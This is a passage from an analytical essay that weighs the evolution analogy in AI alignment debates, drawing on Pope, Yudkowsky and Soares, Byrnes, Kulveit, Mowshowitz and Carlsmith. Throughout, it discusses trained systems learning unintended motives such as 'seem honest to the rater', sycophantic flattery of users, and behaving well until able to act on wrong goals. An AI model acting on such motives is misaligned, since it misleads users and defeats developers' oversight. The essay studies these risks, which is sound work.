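*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* reaches a similar conclusion from the genomic bottleneck, which it calls "the information funnel of DNA". Early humans could not infer from their senses that DNA existed or how their actions affected their fitness. To want fitness, they would have needed an inborn model of DNA and of the many things that influence fitness, which would have taken up much of the genome. An inborn model of food or pain can be short because humans learn the rest from experience.

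A language model is in nearly the opposite position. The text it learns from often describes promises, fairness, cruelty and consent, and it needs some grasp of them to predict what people will write next. Pope expects an AI to form a conception of human values during training, so training can act on it. He also thinks developers can instil a tendency more easily when they have many examples of it, and people have written down a vast number of examples of decent behaviour.

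The argument from the missing concept depends on what the learner's experience contains, not on whether the optimization is nested or how much feedback it gets. If selection had set every synapse of our ancestors directly, as neuroevolution sets the weights of a network, hunter-gatherers would still have had no idea of genes and would still have wanted food, sex and company. Conversely, a nested process could produce people who want fitness if every child learned genetics and people differed, for heritable reasons, in how much they cared about it. The genomic bottleneck does make the problem worse, since a much larger genome could in principle have provided the concept from birth.

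Yudkowsky had made the same point in *Thou Art Godshatter*, so he and Pope agree about why humans lack a desire for genetic fitness. They disagree about whether the explanation applies to a system that has the relevant concept.

But the lack of a concept of inclusive genetic fitness does not explain the whole drift, because people have long had ideas close to it. In the same exchange with Pope, the commenter suggested having many descendants and a powerful family, and said he valued some of these things himself. Pope correctly answered that these are not the same as inclusive genetic fitness, and that people do tend to value them more. But a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would be eager to donate to a sperm bank, even if he had never heard of genes. Our ancestors could understand that goal and probably differed in how much they cared about it, yet few people today have it.

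Something other than a missing concept must have kept that desire weak, and Pope suggests part of the answer. Differences in fitness appear too long after an action for a learner to connect the two easily, so a reward for raising fitness would be rare and would hardly ever influence her thinking. This applies the argument from sparse feedback to the inner loop. Alternatively, desires for food, sex and children may already have worked so well together that an overall desire for descendants would have added little.

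### Social status and love of kin

If evolution could instill desires only for sensations, such as sweetness, it could never have made people want anything as abstract as fitness, however long it had. Eli Tyre, in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, offers social status as a counterexample to that premise. What earns status varies widely between cultures and keeps changing, so children have to learn it. People still use their full intelligence to pursue status, sometimes through decades-long careers that have no counterpart in the ancestral world. They even seek it on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face.

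Tyre contrasts this with male sexual preferences, which he thinks respond to features close to the senses, such as smooth skin. Learning that an attractive woman is infertile does not make her less attractive to most men. He cannot list similar sights and sounds that people want when they want status. After much criticism, he narrowed his claim. He now says that evolution did not align humans with genetic fitness, and that the example of status does not show that aligning AI is easy. But he says it counts against his earlier belief that evolution could never have made people want something abstract.

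Research on hierarchy supports the claim that the status motive is important, but not that it is a single motive. Winegard (2020) cites strong evidence that striving for status is a fundamental human motive. *Dominance in Humans*, by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, distinguishes dominance, which rests on aggression and intimidation, from prestige, which people earn through competence or by benefiting others. If dominance and prestige have different psychological roots, "status" may be an observer's name for the result of several drives.

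Byrnes makes a stronger version of that objection. A boy may want to sit with the popular children at lunch and also want to be a film star, without having any idea that connects the two. Byrnes proposes that the brain has an inborn reward that fires when someone else, especially a friend or an idol, feels good about you. The reward first fires in face-to-face contact, and learning extends it to similar situations such as online conversations. He thinks this works for certain social things because "I am happy" and "you are happy" share a concept, but that it could not work for an arbitrary concept such as genetic fitness.

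On either account, selection made people care about things they had to learn to recognize. This counts against any version of the nesting argument on which a genome can influence only the senses. It weakens Pope's argument much less, because our ancestors could see every day who had respect, whereas a person's genetic fitness becomes clear only after death. Our ancestors also differed in how much they cared about respect, so selection could act on those differences.

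Status is also a proxy, since selection favoured caring about it because it went together with having descendants, so it doesn't count as a success for evolution in the sense that matters to developers. Several of Tyre's critics objected that he had picked the target after seeing the result. We call whatever humans ended up pursuing "human status", and one commenter noted that learning how grooming marks rank among some primates had not made him seek out grooming. People also seek status in video games and obscure hobbies, where success may bring no descendants. Developers need to choose the target in advance, and the example shows only that an indirect process can reach an abstract one.

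Love of kin comes closer to fitness, since the offspring of relatives count towards it. A mother who has unknowingly raised another couple's baby after a hospital mix-up loves that child, so her love does not depend on comparing DNA. She loves a particular person, whom she identifies by cues such as having fed and cared for them, and her love usually survives the discovery that the cues were wrong. Selection therefore instilled a strong and lasting value about something learned, and that value nearly matches fitness. Yudkowsky and Soares's imagined treatment, which replaces a child's DNA and leaves the personality unchanged, depends on the remaining difference between the two.

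### From having a concept to valuing it

Biologists have had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness since Hamilton's work in 1964, but hardly any of them organize their lives around it. Pope can explain this, since human reward circuitry evolved before the concept existed. But the example still shows that, beyond having a concept, a mind needs some further process to connect it to what the mind pursues.

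A language model learns the concepts in its training text, including fraud, flattery and revenge. It needs all of them to predict the text well, but learning to predict text doesn't make any of them a goal. Pope himself stresses that such models predict text without wanting to. To make a system act on its concept of honesty, developers have to train it on examples or scores that favour honest outputs, and the result depends on whether these favour anything else equally. If raters also approve of answers that only sound honest, a system that aims to sound honest may score as well as one that aims to be honest.

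In that case, Pope's point about variation applies to AI as well. Training cannot select for one goal over the other, just as it could not select for doors over red things. The goal the network learns then depends on other factors, such as which is simpler to represent. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares predicts, but does not show, that trained minds will care about odd correlates of the training signal.

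Ancestral humans had no concept of fitness, which made it practically impossible for them to desire it. AI does not face this obstacle, and that is a real difference in its favour. But the difference does not show that an AI will acquire the desire its developers intend. The examples of status and kin suggest that a process can get very close to a target and still produce a desire for a substitute.

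### Modern people as fresh training runs

Yudkowsky's argument treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment, where a finished system is used. Pope argues that no human was trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. People keep learning throughout their lives, from rewards and from errors in their predictions of what they will see and hear. A person born in 1990 started with a genome much like her ancestors' and learned everything else in the modern world. On this view, ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs of the same kind of system on different data, so it is unsurprising that they want different things.

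Pope reinterprets the desire for ice cream along these lines. A modern child wants ice cream because eating it activated her brain's reward circuitry, which made her more inclined to seek it out again. Companies sell foods that trigger these rewards strongly because people will pay for them. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions, but he adds that this isn't easy, since they often use a learned reward function whose exact shape they don't know.

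Two systems that learned from different data usually differ more in behaviour than one system does when it moves between two settings. He also concludes, therefore, that someone who mistakes a difference between two systems for a change in one system will expect trained AIs to be less stable than they are.

The description is accurate for everything that people learn, but the reward circuitry does not retrain. It developed under ancestral selection, and modern people inherit it nearly unchanged. It is therefore an old system in a new environment, which Pope denies is true of the brain as a whole, and this is why sucralose triggers it. His argument moves the failure from the learned values to the rewards but does not remove it. A similar failure could happen in AI training if developers fit a reward function to human judgments of one kind of output and then use it to train a system that produces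 another kind.

Retraining also explains ice cream better than it explains contraception. A woman who was thirty in 1960 had grown up without the pill but could start taking it within months of its approval. She probably already wanted sex without another pregnancy, as did the premodern people who used herbs as contraception, so she did not need a new round of rewards to make her want it. Her case looks much more like fixed desires meeting a new option, which is the pattern Yudkowsky and Soares worry about.

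Retraining also doesn't always make behaviour worse by the standard of the original training. If the system that learned to go to red things is put in mazes with blue doors and still rewarded for reaching doors, it will soon learn to go to doors. If training stops before it learns this, it may keep chasing red objects. Further training in a new environment corrects a system when the rewards there still track what the trainer wants, and makes it worse when they don't. Modern humans get plenty of further training, but their brains still reward them for sweetness and approval, and nothing in their lives rewards them for fitness. A system that stops learning once it is in use can't learn new bad behaviour, but it can't unlearn what it already has either.

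### What it would take to repeat evolution

Pope lists what an AI developer would have to do for a sharp left turn to happen in the way it happened to humans:

1. Deliberately build an obvious inner optimizer, a learner inside the training process, whose own error measure does not mention human values.
2. Give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process that builds it.
3. Let it run with no supervision, limits or correction from the outer process.

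In a later exchange with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, under *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope described these as ways to make AI training actually similar to human evolution. In humans, the inner optimizer is the brain, and its error measure combines inborn rewards with prediction errors. Pope compares a developer who did all this to a car maker that uses armed landmines as hubcaps, and says other car makers can learn nothing from the resulting explosions.

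The figure behind the second condition is a rough estimate. If a brain changes twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds, each brain updates about 1.2 billion times for every update of the genome. Pope uses this estimate mainly to explain why human abilities grew so quickly once culture let people keep part of what each generation had learned. For values, it means that selection could adjust the rewards only once for every 1.2 billion changes those rewards had helped to make.

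AI researchers have tried nested training, but with a far smaller ratio than that. Pope cites a meta-learning method that used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop, and later work that performed about as well with little or no inner loop. He was writing in April 2023, before developers routinely trained models to reason at length before answering. That reasoning might count as a new kind of inner loop.

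The first condition is less far-fetched than the landmine comparison makes it sound. The error measure for predicting the next token also contains no reference to human values, although the text is full of them. And the three conditions describe only evolution's own route to its result, so a developer could avoid all of them and still train a system that heads for red things. Pope could accept this, since he claims that human evolution gives no reason to expect it and that we should find out from experiments on AI. But if a mismatch can also arise without nesting, the absence of nesting is only partly reassuring.

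Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wrote a reply after Pope's essay won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest. Pope reasons that if we understand the mechanism behind the human case, and it doesn't apply to AI, we should stop citing evolution. Kulveit thinks we don't understand the mechanism. Pope claims that other animals can pass information to the next generation only through the genome, because everything they learn is lost when they die. Kulveit disputes this and lists other routes, including parental teaching and imitation, microbes that mothers pass to their young, chemical signals, conditions in the womb, and altered surroundings such as beaver dams.

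Kulveit is right that non-genetic inheritance is widespread. Many young songbirds learn their songs from adults, and young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their mothers. A commenter answered that these channels are far weaker than speech, and that a dam changes the surroundings of young beavers without teaching them anything. Kulveit's best evidence that such channels can carry a lot of information is the mirror neuron, which fires both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. About a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain are mirror neurons. But this is evidence about how monkeys recognize actions, and they are not especially good at imitating them. So Pope was wrong to say "only", but this evidence doesn't undermine his broader point that human culture preserves far more of what individuals learn.

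The correction matters less for values than for abilities, because Pope's screening-off equation already includes the environment, and what a mother teaches her young is part of that environment. But the correction does weaken the claim that nesting fully explains the human drift. Kulveit describes culture as a second evolutionary search that runs on human brains and selects among ideas. The ideal of a small family, for example, can spread from neighbour to neighbour whether or not it helps anyone pass on their genes. If such ideas caused much of the drift, part of the explanation lies outside both the genome and the individual brain.

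Kulveit also observes that evolution kept brains "mostly aligned" in every other species. The genomes of rats and crows also build learning brains with inborn rewards, so their values come from nested optimization too. If nesting alone made near-total drift easy to predict, such drift should be common among animals. It is common in the sense that no rat wants to spread its genes, and laboratory rats readily drink water sweetened with saccharin, which doesn't nourish them. But wild rats mostly live where the food that tastes good still keeps them alive to breed. Nesting helps explain why animals want proxies for fitness, but those proxies moved so far from fitness only because humans rapidly changed their own surroundings.

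## The view that the differences weaken the comparison but not its lesson

Someone can accept both differences and still expect AI systems to end up with goals their developers did not intend. Yudkowsky and Soares do, for two reasons that rest on different evidence. First, they argue that the human case illustrates something natural selection and gradient descent have in common, so the differences are irrelevant. Second, they argue that the differences make the problem worse, because the genome's limited capacity pushed human evolution towards real friendship and honesty, and a neural network has no such limit.

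### What the two processes share

Natural selection and gradient descent both keep whatever improves a measured result, regardless of why it does so. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains this with squirrels. A squirrel that hides nuts in autumn is more likely to survive until spring. It might hide them because it understands winter and plans to breed, or because it has an urge to hide nuts. The urge needs a far simpler brain, and the squirrel's ancestors had to get through the winter long before any of them could have understood it. So the urge evolved, although it works imperfectly. In a handful of studies, squirrels failed to recover 70 per cent or more of the nuts they hid.

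Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent also selects whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour. If developers train an assistant on users' ratings, "do what really helps" and "do what makes the user say it helped" may fit those ratings equally well. They cite sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter their users, as evidence that current systems have learned something like the second.

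Sycophancy shows that a trained system can fail to do what its developers wanted, but it is weaker evidence that the system failed to learn what they trained it to do. If users rated flattery above honest help, the motives to flatter and to help honestly never earned equal scores, and training produced the behaviour that scored best. A clearer example would be a system that learned an unintended motive even though the intended one scored equally well in training.

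The basic point does not depend on evolution. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) discusses how two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new data. Byrnes, in his answer to CuriousApe11, calls evolution a perfectly good example of the general fact that a system trained on a reward need not have that reward as its goal or even know what it is. He adds that anyone who finds the example distracting can use another. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment plans* lists the human case as one reason to expect misaligned goals. It lists separately that many wrong goals are compatible even with good feedback, since a system might behave well until it is able to act on them.

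Soares makes a stronger claim in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He expects trained minds to care about correlates of the training signal "in weird and specific ways", much as people like ice cream frozen but not melted. A correlate is anything that went along with a high score in training. The feature that evolution and training share is a reason to expect that a system will learn some correlate, but not that the correlate will be weird. For example, a system trained to be honest might come to value giving people accurate information, a correlate that few developers would object to. How weird the correlate is depends on which mechanisms are easiest to build, and this may differ greatly between evolution and training.

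### Mowshowitz's reply to Pope

Zvi Mowshowitz used the shared feature to argue against Pope's list of what a developer would have to do to repeat evolution's result. He thinks each condition is stricter than necessary for the danger to arise. An inner optimizer that arises by accident is no safer than one built deliberately. It needs only enough optimization power to win where it conflicts with the outer process, not billions of times more. Supervision only has to be too weak, not absent. His example is culture. Selection has always acted on cultures, and monastic movements whose members had no children limited their own size. But cultures now change much faster than human generations pass, and many are very bad at spreading their members' genes.

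Pope replied that his list covered only a sharp left turn that happens for the same reasons as the human one, not every way a system can acquire wrong goals. That is a fair defence of the list, but it does not rebut Mowshowitz's wider point.

Mowshowitz also questioned why Pope found it reassuring that modern people are fresh training runs. If they are, he argued, then what a mind values depends heavily on its data, the conditions of its training and its abilities at the time, and developers change all of these with each new system. Pope found the objection baffling because, in his view, a system's values have to come from its training, and the programmers matter only through the training they choose. Whether this dependence on training is reassuring depends on how well developers can predict what a change in the data will do.

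His best argument imagines a different history. Suppose human abilities had grown slowly and steadily, and people had consciously worked to spread their genes. Mowshowitz says it would be crazy not to change our expectations about AI in response. But if that history would have made the pessimistic hypothesis less likely, the history we got must make it more likely. If *H* is again the pessimistic hypothesis and *D* the human drift from fitness, then

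P(*H*) = P(*D*) × P(*H* | *D*) + P(not *D*) × P(*H* | not *D*)

The probability of *H* beforehand is an average of what it would be after each possible result, so one result can lower it only if the other would have raised it.

This refutes the claim that the drift is no evidence, but the evidence could still be tiny. Suppose *H* has a prior probability of 50 per cent, and the drift was certain if *H* is true and 98 per cent likely if it is false. If humans had pursued fitness instead, the probability of *H* would have fallen to zero, but the drift raises it only to about 50.5 per cent. Pope's answer fits this example. He called Mowshowitz's alternative history nearly impossible and said it would break almost all his models of how optimization works. It would have surprised him greatly because he was so sure it would not happen, and for the same reason he learns very little from the fact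 that it didn't.

### Proof or prompt

In the discussion under Soares's essay, a critic objected that evolution does not grow minds but only the settings from which minds grow. A defender called this a nitpick and separated two uses of the comparison. The stronger use infers AI drift directly from human drift, which the defender did not find very convincing on its own. The other use helps people notice features of AI training that could produce unwanted goals. They can then stop thinking about evolution and examine AI directly.

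The critic replied that lessons carry over only between processes that share the relevant causes, and that calling both processes "optimization" does not establish that they do. This is a strong objection to the direct inference, but it has little force against using evolution only to suggest what to look for. Those ideas can be tested on networks, and the evidence does not depend on where the ideas came from. If evolution is used only in this way, however, the human case should add almost nothing to anyone's confidence that the failure will occur. Yudkowsky relied on it for more than that when he predicted that the human outcome would happen again.

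### From possibility to probability

The shared feature establishes that an unintended motive is possible. To say how likely one is, we also need to know which motives the training procedure reaches most readily. Let π(*m*) measure how readily it reaches motive *m*, counting only motives that score equally well in training. The probability of ending up with *m* is then

P(*m*) = π(*m*) / Σπ

where Σπ is the total for all those motives. Suppose one intended motive and 999 unintended ones fit the data. If all are equally easy to reach, the chance of an unintended motive is 99.9 per cent. If each unintended motive is ten thousand times harder to reach than the intended one, the chance is about 9 per cent.

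Counting the wrong goals is therefore not enough. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* gives an example himself. In arithmetic modulo *p*, numbers wrap around at *p* as hours do on a clock. A vast number of programs would do this arithmetic correctly for inputs up to a googol (a 1 followed by 100 zeros) and wrongly beyond it. Yet he guesses that the shortest program to work up to a googol would also work beyond it. A search that tries the shortest programs first would then find the right one before the wrong ones, even though the wrong ones far outnumber it.

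The human case shows that natural selection produced an unintended motive. Researchers cannot use it to estimate π for gradient descent, which searches in a different way among different mechanisms. They could estimate π by training many networks on data that fits several motives equally well, then testing which motive each network acquired. They would also need to know how often real training data favors one such motive over the others.

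Showing that unintended motives are likely would not complete the argument, since some unintended motives are harmless. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares treats the step from unintended motives to bad outcomes as separate and more controversial. He claims that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that safety requires getting an AI's values so nearly right. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he accepts that slightly wrong long-term goals could be disastrous if a superintelligent system pursued them as hard as it could. But he thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power, and that such a system can have somewhat strange motives and still behave safely in the situations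 it meets. He compares it to an image classifier that is reliable enough for everyday use even though specially constructed pictures can fool it. This comparison is weaker if the system is capable enough to create new situations for itself, and Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to depend on strange motives in AIs smarter than humans.

The shared-selection argument predicts that trained networks with the same training score will sometimes behave differently in new conditions. It also predicts that more feedback will help only if it covers cases where the intended motive and alternative motives lead to different behaviour, as the mazes with blue doors did. It does not predict how often training will produce the intended motive.

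### How a narrow genome could produce real friends

The second argument starts from the genomic bottleneck, which Yudkowsky and Soares accept as a real difference from AI training. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the reasoning in outline:

1. Among our ancestors, people who seemed to be good friends did better.
2. A person can seem friendly by being friendly, or by acting friendly when it pays and betraying people when that is safe.
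3. The second strategy needs a great deal of detail about when betrayal is safe, and a small genome can't hold a complete guide to lying.
4. Our ancestors also had to seem honest before they were clever enough to judge when a lie would succeed.
5. Selection therefore settled on the simpler solution, genes that build people who really care about their friends and, to some extent, about honesty.
6. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly behaviour in one kind of situation after another without any general motive of friendship.

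In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* (2023), an edited chat with the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky described how step 5 might have happened. Every inborn social tendency has to fit into the few megabytes of the genome that wire the brain. Even a fairly good mutation takes hundreds or thousands of generations to spread through a population before other mutations can build on it. New traits therefore tend to reuse parts that already exist.

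He begins with an animal that gains from trading favours with others of its kind over a long time. It can already predict them by running its own brain in a special mode that simulates being the other animal. To do them favours, it needs to know what they would like, and the easiest way to find out is to notice what its own brain feels during the simulation. A few more circuits make some of that feeling its own, so it winces when a companion drops a rock on his foot. This tendency makes the animal good at earning favours, and also makes it mind, to some degree, when others are hurt.

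*Human Values Are Contingent*, another of the book's supplements, offers a similar account as "one guess" and says the truth is probably more complicated. It adds that the shortcut works only because the person imagining and the person imagined have the same kind of brain. A network has no toes or pain signals, so it can't learn that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own. It has to learn about people from scratch, as things unlike itself. Soares makes the same point in *Niceness is unnatural* and also lists other ways to gain allies, such as having a long record of honesty or a mind that others can easily read. He claims only that a different architecture may respond differently to the same incentives, not that AIs will definitely lack empathy.

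The account is plausible, but it explains a known result after the fact. The contrast with networks is also less sharp for language models than the toe example suggests. A language model uses the same weights to predict what people would write and to write its own answers, so some of the machinery for modelling others will probably be active when it acts. This overlap does not amount to empathy, since, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, predicting what a drunk person will say doesn't require getting drunk. But the overlap does mean that shared machinery is not unique to brains.

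### "Don't steal" and "don't get caught"

Alexander had asked about a child whose parents punish her for stealing. She could learn "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing", and most children learn at least some of the first. He suggested that they might do so without any special inborn help. A five-year-old judges her chances so badly that she gets caught even when she expects not to. Her brain tries both rules, finds that "never steal" works better, and keeps it when she is older and could get away with stealing.

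Yudkowsky gives inborn machinery a much larger role. He compares it to animals that grow thicker fur in cold weather. The cold triggers this growth only in species whose genes already contain the instructions for it. As evidence for inborn social machinery, he cites the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule of the form "if P, then Q". They do better when breaking the rule means cheating than when the cards show plain letters and numbers. This suggests that humans have inborn help in detecting cheats, but it does not show that a dislike of stealing is inborn too. His other evidence, the Soviet failure to raise a new kind of human by training children, is a poor test of how one child learns about stealing cookies.

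If Alexander is right, early incompetence at lying can produce a real scruple against it, even without a small genome. Step 4 of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument likewise depends on the order in which abilities arrive, not on how much information the channel can carry. For language models, the usual order is less favourable. They first learn from human text, which includes many successful lies, and are trained to be honest only afterwards. By then they may already be able to represent "be honest when someone can check". But the same text also teaches them what honesty is, and Carlsmith thinks that learning human concepts so early makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. Early knowledge therefore makes both the intended motive and its rival easier to learn.

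Yudkowsky also allowed that humans arguably do have an imperfect "unless I get caught" rule, which shows when children test what they can get away with. This is a problem for step 3. A small genome can't list the situations in which betrayal is safe, but it may have room for a tendency to learn them from experience, such as a child's sensitivity to whether adults notice a lie.

Later in the chat, Alexander asked whether engineers could give an artificial system the same structure as a brain and the same experience, and have it learn "don't steal". Yudkowsky answered no, because a child's experience isn't in the right format for gradient descent. Alexander concluded that he himself had confused evolution's learning with a child's. But his question was a good one, because if "the same structure" includes the brain's own learning rule and inborn rewards, the answer should be yes, for the same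 reason that Pope's exact copy of a newborn would grow up like the original. Yudkowsky's answer applies to gradient descent on an ordinary network. So the bottleneck matters only through the brain it helped to produce. Engineers who understood that brain could copy the relevant parts without repeating evolution, though nobody yet knows how genes wire a brain for empathy.

### Networks also favour simple solutions

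Yudkowsky and Soares concede that gradient descent has some bias towards simple solutions, but they think natural selection's bias is much stronger. According to a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Yudkowsky thinks this difference makes AI harder to align than humans were, and Pope was not convinced.

Having room for many separate patterns does not mean that a network will learn them. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* describes training as roughly a Bayesian update. It starts from networks with random weights, most of which compute simple functions, and favours those that fit the data. Compare a general rule, "be honest", with a longer one, "be honest except in situation S". If the exception takes *k* extra bits to describe and improves the fit to the training data by *E* bits, the odds in favour of the longer rule are

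2^(*E* − *k*) to 1

With *k* = 30 and no examples that reward the exception, *E* is zero and the odds are about a billion to one against it, however large the network is. If raters instead prefer a comforting lie in situation S, and a hundred examples each improve the fit by half a bit, *E* is 50 and the odds are about a million to one in favour of the exception. This calculation treats the network as an ideal reasoner, which it is not, but it shows that spare room doesn't produce the exceptions unless the training data rewards them.

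On this model, the wide channel is dangerous mainly when feedback is dense and flawed, because the network can learn each mistake the raters repeat as an exception. Selection gathered evidence too slowly for many such exceptions to become encoded in the genome. The formula doesn't predict which rule a network will learn when two rules of similar length fit equally well, such as "be honest" and "seem honest to the rater". Which of those is simpler for a network is an empirical question.

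Simplicity also means different things in the two processes. One side of the debate in *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* argues that a short genetic change can set off a long chain of protein folding, brain growth and learning, none of which the genome has to carry out. A network has to run its solution itself, in a limited number of sequential steps per token. *If Anyone Builds It* puts the limit for Llama 3.1 405B at about 500, although a model can go further by writing out its reasoning. The size of the genome doesn't determine which traits are simpler for a brain than for a network. Empathy may have been a small change to a brain that already imagined other minds but a large one for a network. Honesty could be a smaller change for a language model, which already has the concept, than for a brain.

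The second argument is also hard to reconcile with the ice cream story. A man who was loyal only when it benefited him, and who judged this well enough that nobody noticed, would probably have left more descendants than a truly loyal friend. A wider genome that allowed such exceptions would have brought human behaviour closer to fitness, so the friendship that Yudkowsky and Soares value is itself part of the drift away from it. By their own reasoning, gradient descent should follow its training score more closely than selection followed fitness, at least in conditions like those of training. That helps developers if the score captures what they want, but otherwise harms them.

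### Other species with small genomes

Lions passed through a genomic bottleneck too, and males routinely kill the cubs of rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this themselves and note that many other mammals, including some primates, do the same. They take it as further evidence that kindness is rare and that developers shouldn't expect to get it by accident. The example supports that conclusion, but it also shows that a small genome is not enough to produce kindness. Something else must explain why humans differ from lions, and it might account for most of human kindness.

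Social life is one candidate explanation. The discussion in *The curious case of pretty good human inner/outer alignment* draws on the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Genes spread geographically, so individuals with a cooperative tendency often meet others who share it, and they meet the same partners repeatedly. Under those conditions, cooperation can be advantageous whether the genome is large or small. This explanation is no more encouraging about AI, because a powerful system would have little reason to treat its choices as linked to ours, and it would not have evolved among us.

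People may also be fairly good at spotting faked kindness. *Niceness is unnatural* sets out the argument that sociopaths have not taken over the population and that people whose care for others is easy to verify do better, but it rejects the optimistic conclusion. If real kindness was an advantage because people could detect fakes, the lesson for developers would be about how well they can check a system's motives. Yudkowsky's description of the ancestral world includes an arms race between deceivers and people trying to detect them, in which neither side quite won.

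### One difference, two conclusions

The more natural selection differs from gradient descent, the less we can infer about networks from humans' kindness or from their drift away from what evolution selected for. Yudkowsky and Soares use the difference to argue that kindness will not carry over to AI, but they still expect drift from the training target to do so. *If Anyone Builds It* itself warns against general biological analogies because gradient descent is so unlike natural selection.

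They can answer that the drift needed only what both processes share, whereas kindness needed many particular conditions. That answer is consistent, but its first half is disputed, since Pope attributes the drift to particular conditions too, including a nested learner and a concept that nobody had. Without independent evidence about which human results depend on such conditions, the difference between evolution and AI training should reduce confidence that either result will recur in AI. Mowshowitz accuses Pope of similar selectivity, because Pope often cites likenesses between humans and AIs when they support optimism. Pope replies that brains and networks share causes that work in similar ways, whereas evolution and AI training do not. Carlsmith says that if people worried about alignment count bad behaviour in unfamiliar conditions as evidence, they should count good behaviour too. He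 judged that recent models had generalized fairly well, but found it plausible that their motives would look strange if we really understood them.

The claim about the wide channel can be tested on networks without relying on any account of how humans became kind. If gradient descent mostly stores separate patterns, honesty training should make a model honest in the kinds of conversation it covered but unreliable elsewhere, and less consistent wherever raters reward exceptions. If the bias towards simple functions dominates, training on a few kinds of case should change behaviour in many others, for better or worse. Experiments on how broadly trained traits spread can distinguish between these possibilities.

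## The view that a human lifetime is the better comparison

Some critics of the comparison with evolution think humans are still a useful guide to AI if we look at how one person learns instead of how the species evolved. Experience changes a brain directly, with no second learner in between, and a brain gets feedback all day. So neither indirectness nor sparse feedback distinguishes a human lifetime from AI training. But people who accept this comparison draw opposite conclusions from it, because they disagree about how much depends on who chose the rewards.

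### The genome as source code

Byrnes set out this comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can work out how to do new things in any field, as humans can. Byrnes's example is a program that learns to play the video game Pac-Man. The genome corresponds to the code that engineers write to set up and train the program, and growing up corresponds to the training.

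| Human case | Usual comparison with evolution | Byrnes's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | The engineers, perhaps helped by an automated search over a few settings |
| Genome | Weights | The code that sets up and runs the training |
| Within-lifetime learning | Whatever the trained system learns while in use | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained system in use | The trained system in use |

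Byrnes says that evolution would be a good model of how people will create AGI only if three conditions all held:

1. **Outer + Inner.** People write an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, which searches automatically for an inner one.
2. **Outer As Lead Designer.** The outer algorithm does the real design work, and the people who ran it cannot say how the result works.
3. **Inner As AGI.** The inner algorithm is intelligent without further help from the outer one, just as a person can answer a hard question without first breeding several generations of descendants.

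He accepts that any two of these might hold, but not all three. If the second doesn't hold, engineers design the learning algorithm and an automated search only tunes a few settings, such as the number of layers. If the third doesn't hold, the outer algorithm keeps running while the system is in use, as a brain keeps learning during a conversation. He thinks this is likely.

His main reason is the amount of computation needed to search for a learning algorithm. Automated search works well for programs that take little computation to run and are too complicated to design by hand, such as one that labels images thousands of times a second. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer but rest on a few simple principles. Similarly, engineers who wanted a flying machine with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics instead of running an evolutionary search over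 designs.

This argument is about how people will build AGI, and it settles little about what an AGI would value. Byrnes says he has no idea whether a designed learner or an evolved one would be easier to make safe. An ordinary language model also seems to meet the first two conditions, and it answers questions with its weights fixed. Byrnes excluded GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, because he didn't think its kind of learning was enough for AGI. In the discussion under *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he still holds that language models will never manage a certain kind of "figuring things out", though he says he is not defending this opinion there. He sees their recent mathematical results as small additions that mathematicians can understand with existing concepts. His rejection of the evolution analogy therefore depends on a disputed forecast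 about which systems will matter.

### Pope's weights

Pope reached a similar comparison by asking which evidence best shows how a mind's values relate to the standard it was trained on. In his first post, he gave about 60 per cent of the weight to human learning, 4 per cent to human evolution and 36 per cent to everything else, including economics, game theory and machine learning experiments. He said he had not considered the estimate very deeply. In a later note, he said he had learned more about neural network theory and had moved much of the weight to current machine learning results.

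These percentages describe evidence, not causes. A commenter asked whether they implied that a snake with human intelligence, raised among people and sent to chemistry class, would share 96 per cent of our values. Pope said they did not, because the snake would lack human reward circuitry and so would probably learn to value very different things, even with the same experiences.

Pope also argues that human learning provides more evidence than evolution does. Billions of people, each with a slightly different brain and upbringing, have acquired values, but the human species evolved only once. Researchers can observe and experiment on human learning today, while they have to guess at most of the selection pressures on our ancestors.

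The billions count for less than they seem to, because all these people have nearly the same learning process and reward circuitry. Suppose that this shared design gives the values of any two people a correlation of ρ. As a guide to the average across all possible designs, *n* people are then worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent minds. With ρ at 0.1, eight billion people are worth about ten. The value of ρ is invented, but the total can never exceed 1/ρ, however many people we study. Pope accepts that humans cover only a tiny region of possible minds and replies that human evolution covers an even smaller one. That is a fair reason to prefer human learning to evolution, but not to give it 60 per cent. The billions of lives are far more informative about how different experiences change the values of people who share a design.

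Pope finds that people generally come to value things similar to those they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, or one in which dogs suffer greatly. Pope also thinks she would be very unlikely to wipe out dogs if she gained enormous power.

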